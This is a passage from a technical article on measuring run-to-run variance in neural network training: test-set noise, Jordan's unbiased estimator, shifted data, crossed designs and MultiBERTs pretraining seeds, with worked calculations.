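Some of this noise is unavoidable if training is well calibrated over many runs, meaning that among pictures that 30 percent of runs label as cats, about 30 percent are cats. Jordan proves that for a two-class task with this property and little real difference between runs, the variance in accuracy is about the error rate divided by 2n, where n is the number of test examples. A classifier with a 10 percent error rate on 2,000 examples would then have a noise standard deviation of √(0.1/4,000), or 0.5 points. A developer can calculate this from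 a single run. The formula predicted the spread very closely on 511 two-class versions of CIFAR-10, but calibration may fail on shifted data, so the safest choice is to use the formula only for in-distribution tests.

### Removing the noise

Jordan's main interest is the distribution-wise variance, the variance between runs of the error rate on unlimited data. His proof that the variance on a test set is larger on average uses the formula for the variance of an average. With n examples, this variance is the sum of the covariances of all n² pairs, divided by n². In n of these pairs, an example is paired with itself, and the covariance is just the variance of the result on that example. The other n(n − 1) pairs combine different examples. Their covariance is positive on average if some models are worse overall, because those models tend to fail on both. Averaged over the whole distribution,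 it equals the distribution-wise variance. The expected test-set variance is therefore

(1 − 1/n) × distribution-wise variance + (1/n) × average variance on a single example

Solving for the distribution-wise variance gives Jordan's unbiased estimator:

n/(n − 1) × [variance of the test scores − (1/n²) Σ vᵢ]

Here vᵢ is the variance of the result on example i across runs. The sum of the vᵢ, divided by n², is the variance that independent errors would produce, and the observed variance above that measures real differences between models.

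For the 64-epoch models, the observed standard deviation in test accuracy was 0.149 points, and independent errors would produce 0.145. Subtracting the variances gives 0.0222 − 0.0210 = 0.0012, so the models' true accuracies had a standard deviation of about 0.034 points. (Jordan gives 0.033, presumably from unrounded values.) Real differences made up about a twentieth of the variance in test scores. For the 4-epoch models, the observed standard deviation was 0.56 points and the predicted one was 0.22, and the same calculation gives a standard deviation of 0.52 points for true accuracy.

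The permutation test uses the same comparison, because the average variance after shuffling equals the independent-error term as long as the developer computes every variance by dividing by one less than the number of runs. The test gives a p-value, and the estimator gives the size of the real variance. Both need only a record of which examples each model got right, so developers who have already repeated their training can use them with almost no extra work. With few runs the estimate can be negative, which means that the scores varied less than expected from noise alone.

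Some configurations produce large real differences between runs even on ID data. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases. The standard deviation of the smaller model's test scores was 0.80 points, which fell to 0.21 after the correction. The larger model's fell only from 2.24 to 2.08. Fine-tuning the larger BERT is known to be unstable, and a single run would be risky even for a developer who cares only about ID accuracy.

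### The same models on shifted data

Jordan also trained 1,000 copies of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on ImageNet and applied the estimator to five test sets. ImageNet-V2 is a newer collection of photographs meant to match ImageNet. ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions, and ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings.

| Test set | Distribution-wise standard deviation (points) |
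| --- | --- |
| ImageNet validation | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.071 |
| ObjectNet | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.257 |

The real differences between models were larger on shifted data. If the models' accuracies follow a bell curve, the best and worst of 50 runs will differ on average by more than a percentage point on sketches. This spread is much smaller than the spread on pixelated photographs or on HANS, so a developer cannot predict how large the spread will be just from knowing that a test set is shifted.

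A model's advantage on one shifted set rarely carried over to another. Accuracies on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, which both contain many sketch-like images, had a correlation of about 0.37 (R² = 0.14). Every other pair of test sets had a correlation below 0.1 in absolute value.

A training seed that gives high accuracy on one shifted test set can also do so on another with the same type of shift. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), which proposes a way to make classifiers more robust to damaged images, reports results for eight ResNet-18 models trained with its method from different seeds. Accuracy ranged from 68.2 to 68.5 percent on ImageNet, from 34.2 to 37.6 percent on the damaged images in ImageNet-C, and from 25.8 to 28.9 percent on damaged photographs from ImageNet-V2. The correlation between accuracy on the two damaged sets, calculated from the published scores, is 0.99. The paper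 describes the variation between seeds as minimal, but the model with the best seed really was better at handling damaged images.

*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* repeated Jordan's split-half experiment with ten seeds and two sets of 50 inputs. For handwritten digits, the correlation between the halves was above 0.96, so the models clearly differed in how often a program could prove their answers stable. For photographs of Mars's surface, the correlation fell as low as 0.31, though with ten runs the interval around that value runs from about −0.4 to 0.8. The paper argues that more test data is unlikely to reduce this kind of variance. That seems right for the digits, but a larger test set might well help with the Mars photographs, where the standard deviation across seeds was 5 to 6 points in five of six tests and the binomial formula gives 4 to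 5 points from sampling alone with 100 inputs.

Noise also weakens the measured correlation between ID and OOD accuracy. The ImageNet validation scores of Jordan's models had a standard deviation of 0.118 points. Real differences between the models explain only (0.034/0.118)², or 8 percent, of the variance. Even if true ID accuracy determined accuracy on sketches exactly, the measured correlation could not exceed √0.08, or about 0.29, which is barely distinguishable from zero with fifty runs. Across 1,000 runs, Jordan found a statistically significant correlation between accuracy on the validation set and on ImageNet-Sketch, but it was below 0.1. The true relationship is probably somewhat stronger, but that doesn't help a developer who has only the noisy validation score to choose by.

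### How many runs reveal a real difference

The number of runs that a developer needs to detect real differences depends on how large they are relative to the noise. Let N be the noise variance and T the total variance of the test scores. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the excess at the 5 percent level, the number of runs is approximately

1 + 12.4/(ln(T/N))²

This assumes that scores follow a bell curve and that the developer knows the noise variance well, which is reasonable when the test set has thousands of examples.

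| Case | Noise (points) | Real spread (points) | Runs needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 64 epochs | 0.145 | 0.033 | over 4,000 |
| ImageNet validation, ResNet-18 | 0.113 | 0.034 | about 1,600 |
| ImageNet-Sketch, ResNet-18 | 0.12 (assumed) | 0.257 | about 6 |
| Pixelated ImageNet, ResNet-50 | at most 0.18 | 2.4 | 2 |

This is why D'Amour and colleagues found no clear excess on ordinary ImageNet photographs with 50 runs. Even with Jordan's 1,000 runs, the estimate of 0.034 points has an approximate 95 percent interval from 0 to 0.05. The estimate for ImageNet-V2 is even less certain because that test set is a fifth as large. Detecting a large spread on shifted data takes only a few runs, but measuring it precisely takes about 50, as it did for the BERT models.

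More test images would also make the small ID differences easier to detect. With 100 times as many CIFAR-10 test images, the noise would fall from 0.145 to 0.0145 points, and about five runs would be enough to reveal a real spread of 0.033.

### Why shifted data brings out differences

Jordan calls the cause of the extra variance unknown in the main text, but points in an appendix to a theory from Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*. They analyze logistic regression, which multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose one feature is zero in every training example. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the value of its feature, so this feature's weight stays at its random initial value. The weight has no effect on ID data, where the feature is always zero. On shifted data where the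 feature equals 5, it adds five times that random value to the model's output.

The general result is that training determines the weights in the directions that the training inputs span and leaves the initial weights unchanged in perpendicular directions. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of shift. In an in-support shift, the new data contains only inputs that could have appeared in training, perhaps in different proportions, such as more cats outdoors and fewer indoors. In an out-of-support shift, the new data contains some inputs that could not have appeared in training, such as photographs taken at night when all the training photographs were taken by day. According to the theory, the initial weights affect performance only under out-of-support shifts.

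Jordan takes his results to confirm that the theory holds for neural networks, because the variance was 13 times as large on ImageNet-Sketch as on the more familiar photographs of ImageNet-V2. The comparison fits the theory, but it involves only a few datasets and does not isolate the effect of the initial weights. In the linear model, the order of the training data cannot affect the final weights, but Li and colleagues found that data order and initial weights had similar effects on the OOD accuracy of their bracket classifiers. Jordan also trained his networks with weight decay, which in a linear model would gradually shrink the unused weights toward zero.

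Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, found something similar to the linear result in a real but tiny neural network. They trained a network with 4,810 weights to recognize digits and calculated how small changes in the initial weights would affect the final ones. In about 3,000 of the 4,810 independent directions, training left the change almost unaltered. Changing the final weights in these directions barely affected predictions for test digits, but it affected predictions for images of random noise about as much as changes in other directions did. Training amplified changes in another 500 or so directions, which did affect predictions for ordinary digits. These experiments show how differences can go undetected on ID data, but random noise is a much more extreme shift than a new camera.

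*Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) deliberately searched for hidden differences between networks. It started from one trained network and changed its weights along directions that hardly affected task performance. The resulting networks kept an ID accuracy of at least 99 percent but failed under different conditions. One lost accuracy first when input signals became rare, and another was the only one to lose accuracy when they became strong. D'Amour and colleagues derived a related result for simplified networks with random first-layer weights. A small shift chosen to harm one network could triple its error while barely affecting another with the same ID error.

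The training data can also change how much runs differ. *Testing machine-learned distributions against Monte Carlo data* (2026) repeatedly trained a model to reproduce the results of particle-physics simulations. The runs agreed closely when they used all the simulations and less closely when the researchers left some out. The theory would predict this, because the omitted simulations had constrained the model. For language models, *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) links inconsistent OOD behavior to the composition of the training data and to simplicity bias, the tendency of training to favor simple rules.

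### More examples or more runs

A developer who wants a more precise estimate of a configuration's mean accuracy can test on more examples or train more models. *Memory or a Clock?* gives a formula for the variance of the mean, which for R runs and n examples becomes

σ²(run)/R + σ²(run × example)/(R·n) + σ²(example)/n

The first term comes from real differences between models. The second comes from runs that do better on some examples and worse on others, as with Jordan's independent errors. The last comes from happening to draw easy or hard examples, which affects every run equally. If a model's answers are partly random, as the game-playing agents' were in that study, evaluation noise adds another term that also falls with repeated evaluation of the same models.

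For the CIFAR-10 models, the three terms for a single run correspond to standard deviations of about 0.03, 0.145 and 0.18 points. The last is calculated by subtracting the variance of the independent errors from the binomial variance. Even 60,000 runs cannot reduce the uncertainty below 0.18 points, because every run uses the same 10,000 test images. For pixelated photographs, the first term dominates.

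| Design | Standard error, CIFAR-10 (points) | Standard error, pixelated ImageNet (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One run | 0.23 | 2.4 |
| Ten runs, same images | 0.18 | 0.8 |
| One run, ten times as many images | 0.08 | 2.4 |

Adding test examples therefore helps more than adding runs when most of the uncertainty comes from independent errors and the choice of examples, as it usually does on ID data. Adding runs helps more when the models really differ. In the particle-physics study, each trained model generated a million samples, and generating more would have barely changed the uncertainty because nearly all of it came from differences between runs. When a developer compares two configurations on the same test set, the luck of drawing easy or hard examples largely cancels, but independent errors and real differences between models remain.

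The number of runs needed also depends on the score. *Memory or a Clock?* estimates that about ten runs per method are enough to detect a 10-point difference in final success. Detecting the same difference in a yes-or-no verdict on whether an agent ever learned the task would take about 100 runs per method, because 76 percent of the variance in that verdict is evaluation noise. Testing each saved agent ten times and averaging the verdicts would remove about two thirds of the variance. In that study, three extra evaluations took about a minute per run, while training a new agent took five or six minutes.

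Averaging scores over several shifted datasets makes the result more stable across training runs, but it can hide how much runs vary on a single dataset. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations to estimate how reliable its answers are. When the test task differed from the training task, the standard deviation of one probe's score over five seeds was 0.10 on a single dataset and 0.05 for the average of three. If the seed's effects on the three datasets were unrelated and equal in size, the standard deviation of the average would be about 0.10/√3, or 0.06. The paper cites the 0.05 figure to support its single-seed results, but someone who uses the probe on only one kind of data still faces the larger spread.

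## Five benchmarks: which source of randomness matters most

One seed usually sets the initial weights, the data order and several other random choices together, so repeated runs show how much models vary but not why. Bouthillier and colleagues measured the sources separately on five tasks:

- classifying CIFAR-10 images
- labeling each pixel of a photograph with the object it belongs to
- judging with BERT whether a film review is positive
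- judging with BERT whether one text implies another
- predicting how strongly a protein fragment binds to a molecule of the immune system

For each source of randomness, the researchers trained 200 models, changing only that source's seed from one model to the next. The sources included initial weights, data order, augmentation, dropout and the choice of data. To vary the data, they drew a training set at random from the available examples, allowing repeats, and tested the model on examples left out of the draw. They also ran three kinds of automatic hyperparameter search 20 times each, with up to 200 trials per search. Grid search, one of the three, has no randomness of its own, so they moved the limits of the grid slightly each time.

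Resampling the data caused the most variance. Changing the initial weights usually caused less than half as much. Changing the data order and repeating the hyperparameter search each caused about as much variance as changing the initial weights. Longer searches would probably not have reduced the variation between searches, because in most cases it had leveled off before 50 trials.

All of these results are for in-distribution data. The figure for resampling includes test-set noise because each new draw changed the test examples as well as the training examples. On the three classification tasks, the binomial formula for this noise alone gave a spread close to the observed one. Runs that share a test set do not have this source of variation. The ranking therefore does not show that a new training set changes a model more than new initial weights do.

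### Why the parts do not add up

Bouthillier and colleagues warn that the total variance is not the sum of the variances from each source of randomness. Summers and Dinneen found a large discrepancy between the two when they trained 100 CIFAR-10 classifiers for each of several sources.

| What changed between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) |
| --- | --- |
| Initial weights | 0.23 |
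| Data order | 0.25 |
| Augmentation | 0.23 |
| Rounding on the graphics processor | 0.22 |
| All four | 0.26 |
| One bit of one initial weight | 0.21 |

If the four sources had separate effects, their variances would add, giving a standard deviation of 0.47 points, but the measured standard deviation was 0.26.

Interactions between the sources can explain this. Let the score of a model with initial weights i and data order j be

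yᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + cᵢⱼ

Here aᵢ is the advantage of those initial weights averaged over all data orders, bⱼ is the advantage of that order averaged over all initial weights, and cᵢⱼ is the effect of their particular combination. Call their variances A, B and C. If a developer changes only the initial weights, the scores have an average variance of A + C, because each new set of weights also makes a new combination. Changing only the order gives B + C, and changing both gives A + B + C, so adding the first two variances would count C twice. If A and B are close to zero, changing either source alone produces nearly the full variance, and so does a one-bit change if training amplifies it enough.

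In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the standard deviation of small language models' prediction error was 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the initial weights did, and 0.0072 when only the data order did. From these figures, about 63 percent of the variance can be attributed to the combination of the two sources, 23 percent to the initial weights alone, and 14 percent to the data order alone. These shares are very rough because each condition had only five models. *The FID Lottery* (2026) found a similar overlap in an image generator, where the variances from three sources added up to 0.248 although the total variance was 0.192.

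When Summers and Dinneen changed one bit in a linear model, its test predictions stayed the same, but they varied once the model had a single hidden layer. On handwritten digits, a one-bit change made two networks disagree on 0.30 percent of test images, compared with 0.56 percent when all sources of randomness varied.

### The floor left by varying only the seed

Whatever a developer holds fixed affects every run in the same way, so more runs cannot average out its luck. Suppose that a single run has variance σ² when everything varies, and that two runs in the same experiment have correlation ρ because they share the fixed choices. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. For k runs, there are k variances of σ² and k(k − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by k² gives the variance of the mean:

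σ²/k + ((k − 1)/k)ρσ²

As k grows, the first term approaches zero and the second approaches ρσ². Bouthillier and colleagues use this formula to explain why an average over many seeds can still be unreliable.

As an invented example, suppose scores have a standard deviation of 5 points when the seed, the training set and the hyperparameter search all change. The seed contributes 16 of the total variance of 25, and the other two contribute 9. Runs that share a training set and a search have a correlation of 9/25, or 0.36. The mean of ten such runs with different seeds has a variance of 25/10 + 0.9 × 0.36 × 25 = 10.6, so its true standard error is 3.3 points.

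| Runs | True standard error, only the seed changes | Standard error calculated from those runs | True standard error, everything changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5.0 | none | 5.0 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

A developer who changes only the seed across ten runs sees a spread of 4 points between runs and calculates a standard error of 4/√10, or 1.3 points, which is far too small. Even an unlimited number of seeds gives an estimate only as precise as one from 1/0.36, or about 2.8, runs in which everything changes.

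Bouthillier and colleagues tested how close cheaper designs come to the ideal one, in which every run has its own hyperparameter search. One hundred ideal runs took 1,070 hours. Searching once and reusing the result for 100 runs took 21 hours, which is 51 times less. The precision of the cheaper design depended on what else they varied:

- With new initial weights only, 100 runs were worth at most about two ideal runs.
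- With new data only, they were worth between two and ten.
- With everything new except the hyperparameters, they were worth between two and 100, depending on the task.

Varying more sources of randomness takes no extra compute, and it makes the average more precise because the runs are less alike, which lowers ρ. The 51-fold saving in compute is for equal numbers of runs, 100 in each design, not for equal precision. Where the best low-compute design was only as precise as two ideal runs, two ideal runs would have taken about the same time, 21 hours. The low-compute design matched the ideal one only on the protein task.

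Developers can also leave a source of randomness fixed by accident. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), which tests a model that combines images and text, the seed controlled the initial weights and dropout but not the data order, so all three runs in each group saw the training examples in the same order. The paper discloses this and calls its standard deviations a lower bound. Adding more seeds of the same kind would not average out the effect of that one order.

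### Hyperparameters: fixed or random

Whether the luck of a hyperparameter search counts as error depends on what the developer wants to judge. A developer who publishes one recipe with all its settings is judging that configuration. Other people will train with the same settings, so the hyperparameters are fixed and only the other sources of randomness need to vary. If the claim is instead that a method works well after tuning, the developer is judging the whole procedure, including the search. Another search would have found different settings, so the hyperparameters are random and each run needs its own search. Statisticians make the same distinction between fixed effects, whose particular values matter, and random effects, whose values are a sample from a larger collection.

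*Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research* (Hagmann, Meier and Riezler, 2023) gives an example in which this choice reverses the result. The researchers trained a language model to summarize news, using both ordinary fine-tuning and a newer method that adds a penalty of strength λ. With the best settings for each, the newer method scored 44.4 on a measure of word overlap with human summaries, and ordinary fine-tuning scored 44.1. When the newer method's scores were averaged over three values of λ, two types of noise and five seeds, the result was 42.2, while ordinary fine-tuning averaged 44.2.

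λ accounted for 8 to 28 percent of the variance in the scores of individual summaries, depending on the measure, and the seed for less than 1 percent. Most of the rest came from differences between the summaries. But the three values of λ were taken from a list of options in an earlier paper, not found by three separate searches, and the largest performed badly. The average of 42.2 applies to a developer who picks one of the three at random, and one who tuned λ would probably avoid the bad value. Bouthillier and colleagues measured the variation that remains after tuning, which is what matters when judging a tuning procedure.

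### Crossed designs and variance components

Unlike an experiment that changes one source at a time, a crossed design can separate A, B and C because it combines every value of one source with every value of another. The following invented example crosses three sets of initial weights with three data orders and gives the OOD accuracy of the nine models.

| | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
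| Weights 1 | 57 | 53 | 58 | 56 |
| Weights 2 | 55 | 60 | 65 | 60 |
| Weights 3 | 62 | 67 | 63 | 64 |
| Mean | 58 | 60 | 62 | 60 |

The random-effects model is the equation given earlier, yᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + cᵢⱼ, with the three effects treated as independent random draws. The calculation uses mean squares, which are sums of squared differences divided by the number of differences that are free to vary:

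1. The row means differ from 60 by −4, 0 and 4. Each is an average of three scores, so the mean square for initial weights is 3 × (16 + 0 + 16)/2 = 48.
2. The column means differ from 60 by −2, 0 and 2, which gives 3 × (4 + 0 + 4)/2 = 12 for data order.
3. Subtracting the row and column effects from each score leaves the part due to the combination. For the first model, this is 57 − 56 − 58 + 60 = 3. The squares of all nine remainders add up to 54, and four of them are free to vary, so their mean square is 54/4 = 13.5.

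Random variation among the combinations also makes the row means differ, so the mean square for rows has an expected value of 3A + C. The estimate of C is 13.5, which makes the estimate of A (48 − 13.5)/3 = 11.5. For data order, the same calculation gives (12 − 13.5)/3 = −0.5. A variance cannot be negative, so researchers usually report zero. The total is 25, of which the initial weights account for 46 percent and the combination for 54 percent. With one run per cell, C also includes any randomness that neither seed controls.

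The same table shows that varying only one source of randomness can mislead. The standard deviation between the three sets of initial weights is 3.6 points with order 1 but 7 points with order 2. The variance between initial weights is 25 when averaged over the three orders, and the variance between orders is 13 when averaged over the three sets of weights. These add up to 38, well above the total variance.

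Nine runs are far too few for firm conclusions. If initial weights had no average effect, the ratio of their mean square to that of the remainder would still be at least this large about 13 percent of the time. A crossed design is useful for finding out where the variance comes from, but it estimates the mean less precisely than independent runs do, because it reuses the same few weights and orders. The nine crossed runs give a standard error of √(11.5/3 + 13.5/9), or 2.3 points, while nine runs with new weights and a new order each time would give √(25/9), or 1.7.

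### Seeds, maps and evaluation noise

*Memory or a Clock?* uses a crossed design to separate the effects of training seeds from those of test conditions. It trains two kinds of agent, one with memory and one without, on the same 30 seeds. The agents search for a ball in XLand-MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds. After training, each agent plays each of 64 test maps three times, choosing its actions partly at random. These repeated games help separate the effect of a particular combination of seed and map from evaluation noise.

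For the agent without memory, the variance components for a single game (scored 1 for success and 0 for failure) were as follows.

| Component | Variance for one game | Contribution to the variance between runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seed | 0.0032 | 0.0032 |
| Seed and map combined | 0.0184 | 0.0003 |
| Evaluation noise | 0.1313 | 0.0021 |
| Map | 0.0911 | none, because every run plays the same maps |

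A run's score is an average over 64 games, one per map, so the contributions of evaluation noise and of the combination of seed and map shrink by a factor of 64, but the seed component does not. The seed therefore contributes the most to differences between runs, even though it contributes the least to variation in a single game's score. The 95 percent interval for the seed component is wide even with 30 seeds, from 0.0012 to 0.0053.

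These components also show which extra work is useful. Detecting a 5-point difference in final success between the two agents takes 43 seeds. Evaluating each model three times instead of once reduces this only to 36, because most of the variance comes from the seeds. For a claim about new maps, the random choice of the 64 maps also matters. It adds 0.0911/64 to the variance of the memory-free agent's mean score, which gives a 95 percent interval a margin of 7.4 points regardless of the number of seeds. Estimating the gap between the agents to within 5 points takes 21 seeds on these maps but 178 if the claim covers new ones. Adding maps would take much less work than adding that many seeds. The new maps would come from the same generator, so this is not a distribution shift.

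Bouthillier and colleagues recommend pairing, which means giving both methods the same seeds and data so that some of the random variation cancels when they are compared. In the grid-world study, the two agents' final scores had standard deviations of 8.7 and 8.2 points across seeds. If the scores were uncorrelated, the gap between the agents would have a standard deviation of about 12.0 points, and its published interval implies about 12.2. Sharing seeds therefore did not reduce the variation in the gap, although sharing the test maps helped.

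### Hardware

Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Randomness in Neural Network Training* (2022), compared hardware rounding with all the sources that a seed controls. They trained ten models per condition, or five for ImageNet. Two ResNet-50 models disagreed on 14.7 percent of ImageNet test images when they differed only in rounding, and on 14.9 percent when they differed only in their seeds. Removing either source alone would therefore do little to make the models agree.

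Zhuang and colleagues also found that accuracy on a single class varied up to 4 times as much as overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 and up to 23 times as much on CIFAR-100. They conclude that randomness disproportionately harms performance on some parts of the data. Test-set noise can explain much of this. Each CIFAR-10 class has a tenth of the test images, which alone would increase the noise by a factor of √10, or 3.2. Each CIFAR-100 class has a hundredth, which gives a factor of 10. In a set of celebrity photographs, the rate at which models missed positive examples varied 4.6 times as much for men as for everyone together. Only about one positive example in 17 was a man, so noise alone would give a factor of about 4 if the test set had the same proportions. A permutation test would show whether the models really differed more on these groups.

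Turning off hardware variation can make training much slower. On one common processor, deterministic training took 1 percent more computing time for one network and 85 percent more for another. The largest slowdown was on an older processor, where training took about 7.5 times as long. Google's TPU chips are deterministic by design, but Zhuang and colleagues found that the order of the examples still affects rounding on these chips, even when the entire training set forms one batch. A developer who only wants to measure the total spread can leave hardware variation on. Isolating one source of variation or reproducing a particular model requires deterministic routines.

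### Initialization, data order and shifted data

Studies disagree somewhat about whether initial weights or data order matters more. Bouthillier and colleagues found that the two have similar effects, as did Summers and Dinneen. In *The FID Lottery*, varying the initial weights produced a standard deviation of 0.294 in a measure of image quality, and varying the data order produced 0.221. A few bad runs accounted for most of the variation from data order. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) suggests that data order may matter slightly more, but it studied which texts influence a model at each stage of training, not accuracy.

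The similar effects on ID data may reveal little about the sources themselves, because any change to the course of training may simply redraw the errors on each example with the same probabilities. If errors are independent, as in Jordan's hypothesis, the probability that exactly one of two runs gets example i right is 2εᵢ(1 − εᵢ). The variance of the test score is then the average of this probability over the test set, divided by 2n. Summers and Dinneen's classifiers disagreed on 10.7 percent of 10,000 test images, so independent errors would give a standard deviation of up to √(0.107/20,000), or 0.23 points. This is close to the spread they measured for every source. Real differences between models can be much larger on shifted data, and they might depend on the source in a different way.

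Li and colleagues provide some direct evidence about shifted data. Data order and initial weights mattered about equally for their bracket classifiers, and OOD accuracy could vary by more than 90 points among three runs that differed in only one of the two. They note that Dodge and colleagues (2020) also found that the two sources had comparable effects when fine-tuning BERT. Sahu and Pandey's results with a website agent suggest that the choice of training data can have a large effect too. None of these studies repeats the full five-task ranking on shifted data, so a developer has no good reason to vary one source and ignore the others.

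A good result may also depend on the combination of initial weights and data order, rather than on either alone. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) pretrained models with every combination of ten sets of initial weights and ten data orders, then measured how well they generalized after fine-tuning. A seed's original score had a correlation of −0.12 with the average score of its initial weights under other data orders, and 0.02 with the average score of its data order under other initial weights. These correlations are imprecise because there were only ten seeds, and each combination had only one pretraining run. Still, they don't support searching for good initial weights and reusing them with a new data order.

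In a separate analysis, the same paper attributes 89.9 percent of the variance in generalization to the pretraining seed and about a tenth to everything that changed during fine-tuning. Bouthillier and colleagues could not detect this effect in their BERT experiments, because every run started from the same pretrained weights and changing the initialization affected only the small classifier on top. Measuring it requires a nested design, in which a researcher repeats pretraining and then fine-tunes each pretrained model several times.

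## MultiBERTs: repeating pretraining and fine-tuning separately

A checkpoint is a saved set of weights from which anyone can continue training. All 100 of McCoy and colleagues' BERT models started from the same checkpoint, the one that Google released. Let the score of a model from fine-tuning run f, starting from the checkpoint of pretraining run p, be

y(p, f) = μ + a(p) + b(p, f)

Here a(p) is the effect of checkpoint p on the score of every model fine-tuned from it, and b(p, f) is the random effect of fine-tuning run f from that checkpoint. Their variances are σ²_P and σ²_F. With a single checkpoint, every score contains the same a(1), so the average of 100 scores estimates μ + a(1) instead of μ, and the scores differ only because of b. The 12-point standard deviation on lexical overlap therefore estimates σ_F for that checkpoint but doesn't constrain σ_P.

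### Five pretrainings with twenty fine-tunings each

D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT-large, which has 340 million parameters, five times with different seeds. They then fine-tuned each checkpoint 20 times per task and tested whether the models relied on gender stereotypes.

In one task, the model rates how similar two sentences are. The stress test compares "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and with "a man is walking", and likewise for many other professions. The gap between the two ratings measures how strongly the model associates a profession with women. D'Amour and colleagues found that the correlation between this gap and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the 100 models, although the models' ratings on the ordinary test all had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings. In the other task, the model decides which person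 a pronoun refers to. Accuracy was between 96.0 and 96.5 percent, while the gender correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Changing only the seeds therefore produced about as wide a range as earlier work had found among systems of different types (0.31 to 0.55).

We can estimate how much of the variation came from pretraining using the F statistic, written Q here. Q is 20 times the variance of the five checkpoint averages, divided by the variance among models from the same checkpoint. The numerator has an expected value of 20σ²_P + σ²_F and the denominator has an expected value of σ²_F, so σ²_P/σ²_F is approximately (Q − 1)/20. The shares below follow from the published ratios.

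| Score | Q | Share of variance from pretraining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence similarity, gender correlation | 9.7 | 30% |
| Pronouns, gender correlation | 7.9 | 26% |
| Pronouns, ordinary accuracy | 49.0 | 71% |
| MNLI, same genres as in training | 1.7 | 3% |
| MNLI, other genres | 20.2 | 49% |
| MNLI with spelling errors | 25.1 | 55% |
| HANS | 5.0 | 16% |

Five checkpoints allow only a rough estimate of these shares. If the scores follow a bell curve, the 95 percent interval for the 30 percent share runs from about 10 to 80 percent. D'Amour and colleagues doubt that their data meet the assumptions of a formal test.

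They also tested the five checkpoints, without fine-tuning, on StereoSet, which measures whether a language model prefers stereotyped completions to other sensible ones. The best and worst overall scores were 3.35 points apart. The top six models on the public leaderboard were closer together than that, even though they differed in size, architecture and training data.

### Twenty-five BERT checkpoints

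Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, pretrained BERT-base, a smaller version of BERT, 25 times with new initial weights and a new data order each time. They released all the checkpoints so that others could study the variation without repeating the pretraining. Each pretraining run took 4.5 days on 16 of Google's TPU chips, or 1,728 chip-hours. For the benchmark tasks, the researchers fine-tuned each checkpoint five times.

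Repeating pretraining added to the variation that McCoy and colleagues had seen on HANS, as they expected. On HANS examples where the shortcuts give the wrong answer, two models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint agreed 88.3 percent of the time, compared with 81.9 percent for two models from different checkpoints. The corresponding figures for MNLI were 93.6 and 90.1 percent. Accuracy on those HANS examples varied by nearly 20 points across pretraining seeds.

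For gender bias, Sellam and colleagues used Winogender, a set of pronoun sentences about 60 occupations. They froze BERT's weights and trained a small classifier on top, five times per checkpoint. Accuracy was about the same for every checkpoint, at 62.6 percent with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, but the gender correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. The standard deviation of the 25 checkpoint averages was 0.11, compared with 0.05 for averages of five models picked at random from the whole collection. Even allowing for rounding, this implies that the pretraining seed accounts for at least two thirds of the variance in gender correlation. D'Amour and colleagues' results imply a share of about a quarter for a similar test. One likely reason is that fine-tuning can change much less when BERT's weights are frozen.

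The share also depends on whether variance is measured in total scores or in single answers. Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, pretrained BERT ten times at each of five sizes and fine-tuned each checkpoint five times. Fine-tuning caused two to eight times as much variance as pretraining in the correctness of a single answer on ordinary test data. Much of this variance cancels when the answers are averaged into a score, as Jordan's independent errors do. By contrast, *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* attributes 73.6 percent of the variance in its generalization scores to the pretraining seed, even with randomly sampled seeds.

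Researchers therefore can't safely assume a single ratio, and to estimate it they need to fine-tune some checkpoints at least twice. The variance of the checkpoint averages overestimates σ²_P by σ²_F/F, where F is the number of fine-tunings per checkpoint, so that amount has to be subtracted. *Pruning DNA Sequence* (2026), on language models for genetic data, measures fine-tuning variation with three runs from one checkpoint and pretraining variation with three new checkpoints, each fine-tuned once. The second spread contains both sources of variation because each new checkpoint also had a new fine-tuning run. With only three runs in each group, subtracting one variance from the other would give a very unreliable estimate of the pretraining variance.

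### Which findings about BERT held up

By 2021, thousands of papers had reported on BERT, and most published results relied on a few public checkpoints. Sellam and colleagues compared Google's checkpoint with the 25 new ones on ten test sets. Its ordinary accuracy was fairly typical. It scored within the range of the new checkpoints on most tasks, but it beat all of them at recognizing duplicate questions and did worse on SQuAD, which tests answering questions about a passage. By the formula for the range, one more run of the same procedure would fall outside the range of 25 about 8 percent of the time, or on 0.8 of ten test sets on average, so a single outlier would be weak evidence that a checkpoint is unusual.

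The SQuAD gap is harder to attribute to chance, since the MultiBERTs models scored 1.9 to 2.9 points higher than Google's checkpoint on SQuAD 2.0 (95 percent interval). However, they were also trained for twice as many steps, on longer passages and a more recent copy of the data. Models that had completed only half of this training matched Google's checkpoint on SQuAD but scored lower on other tasks.

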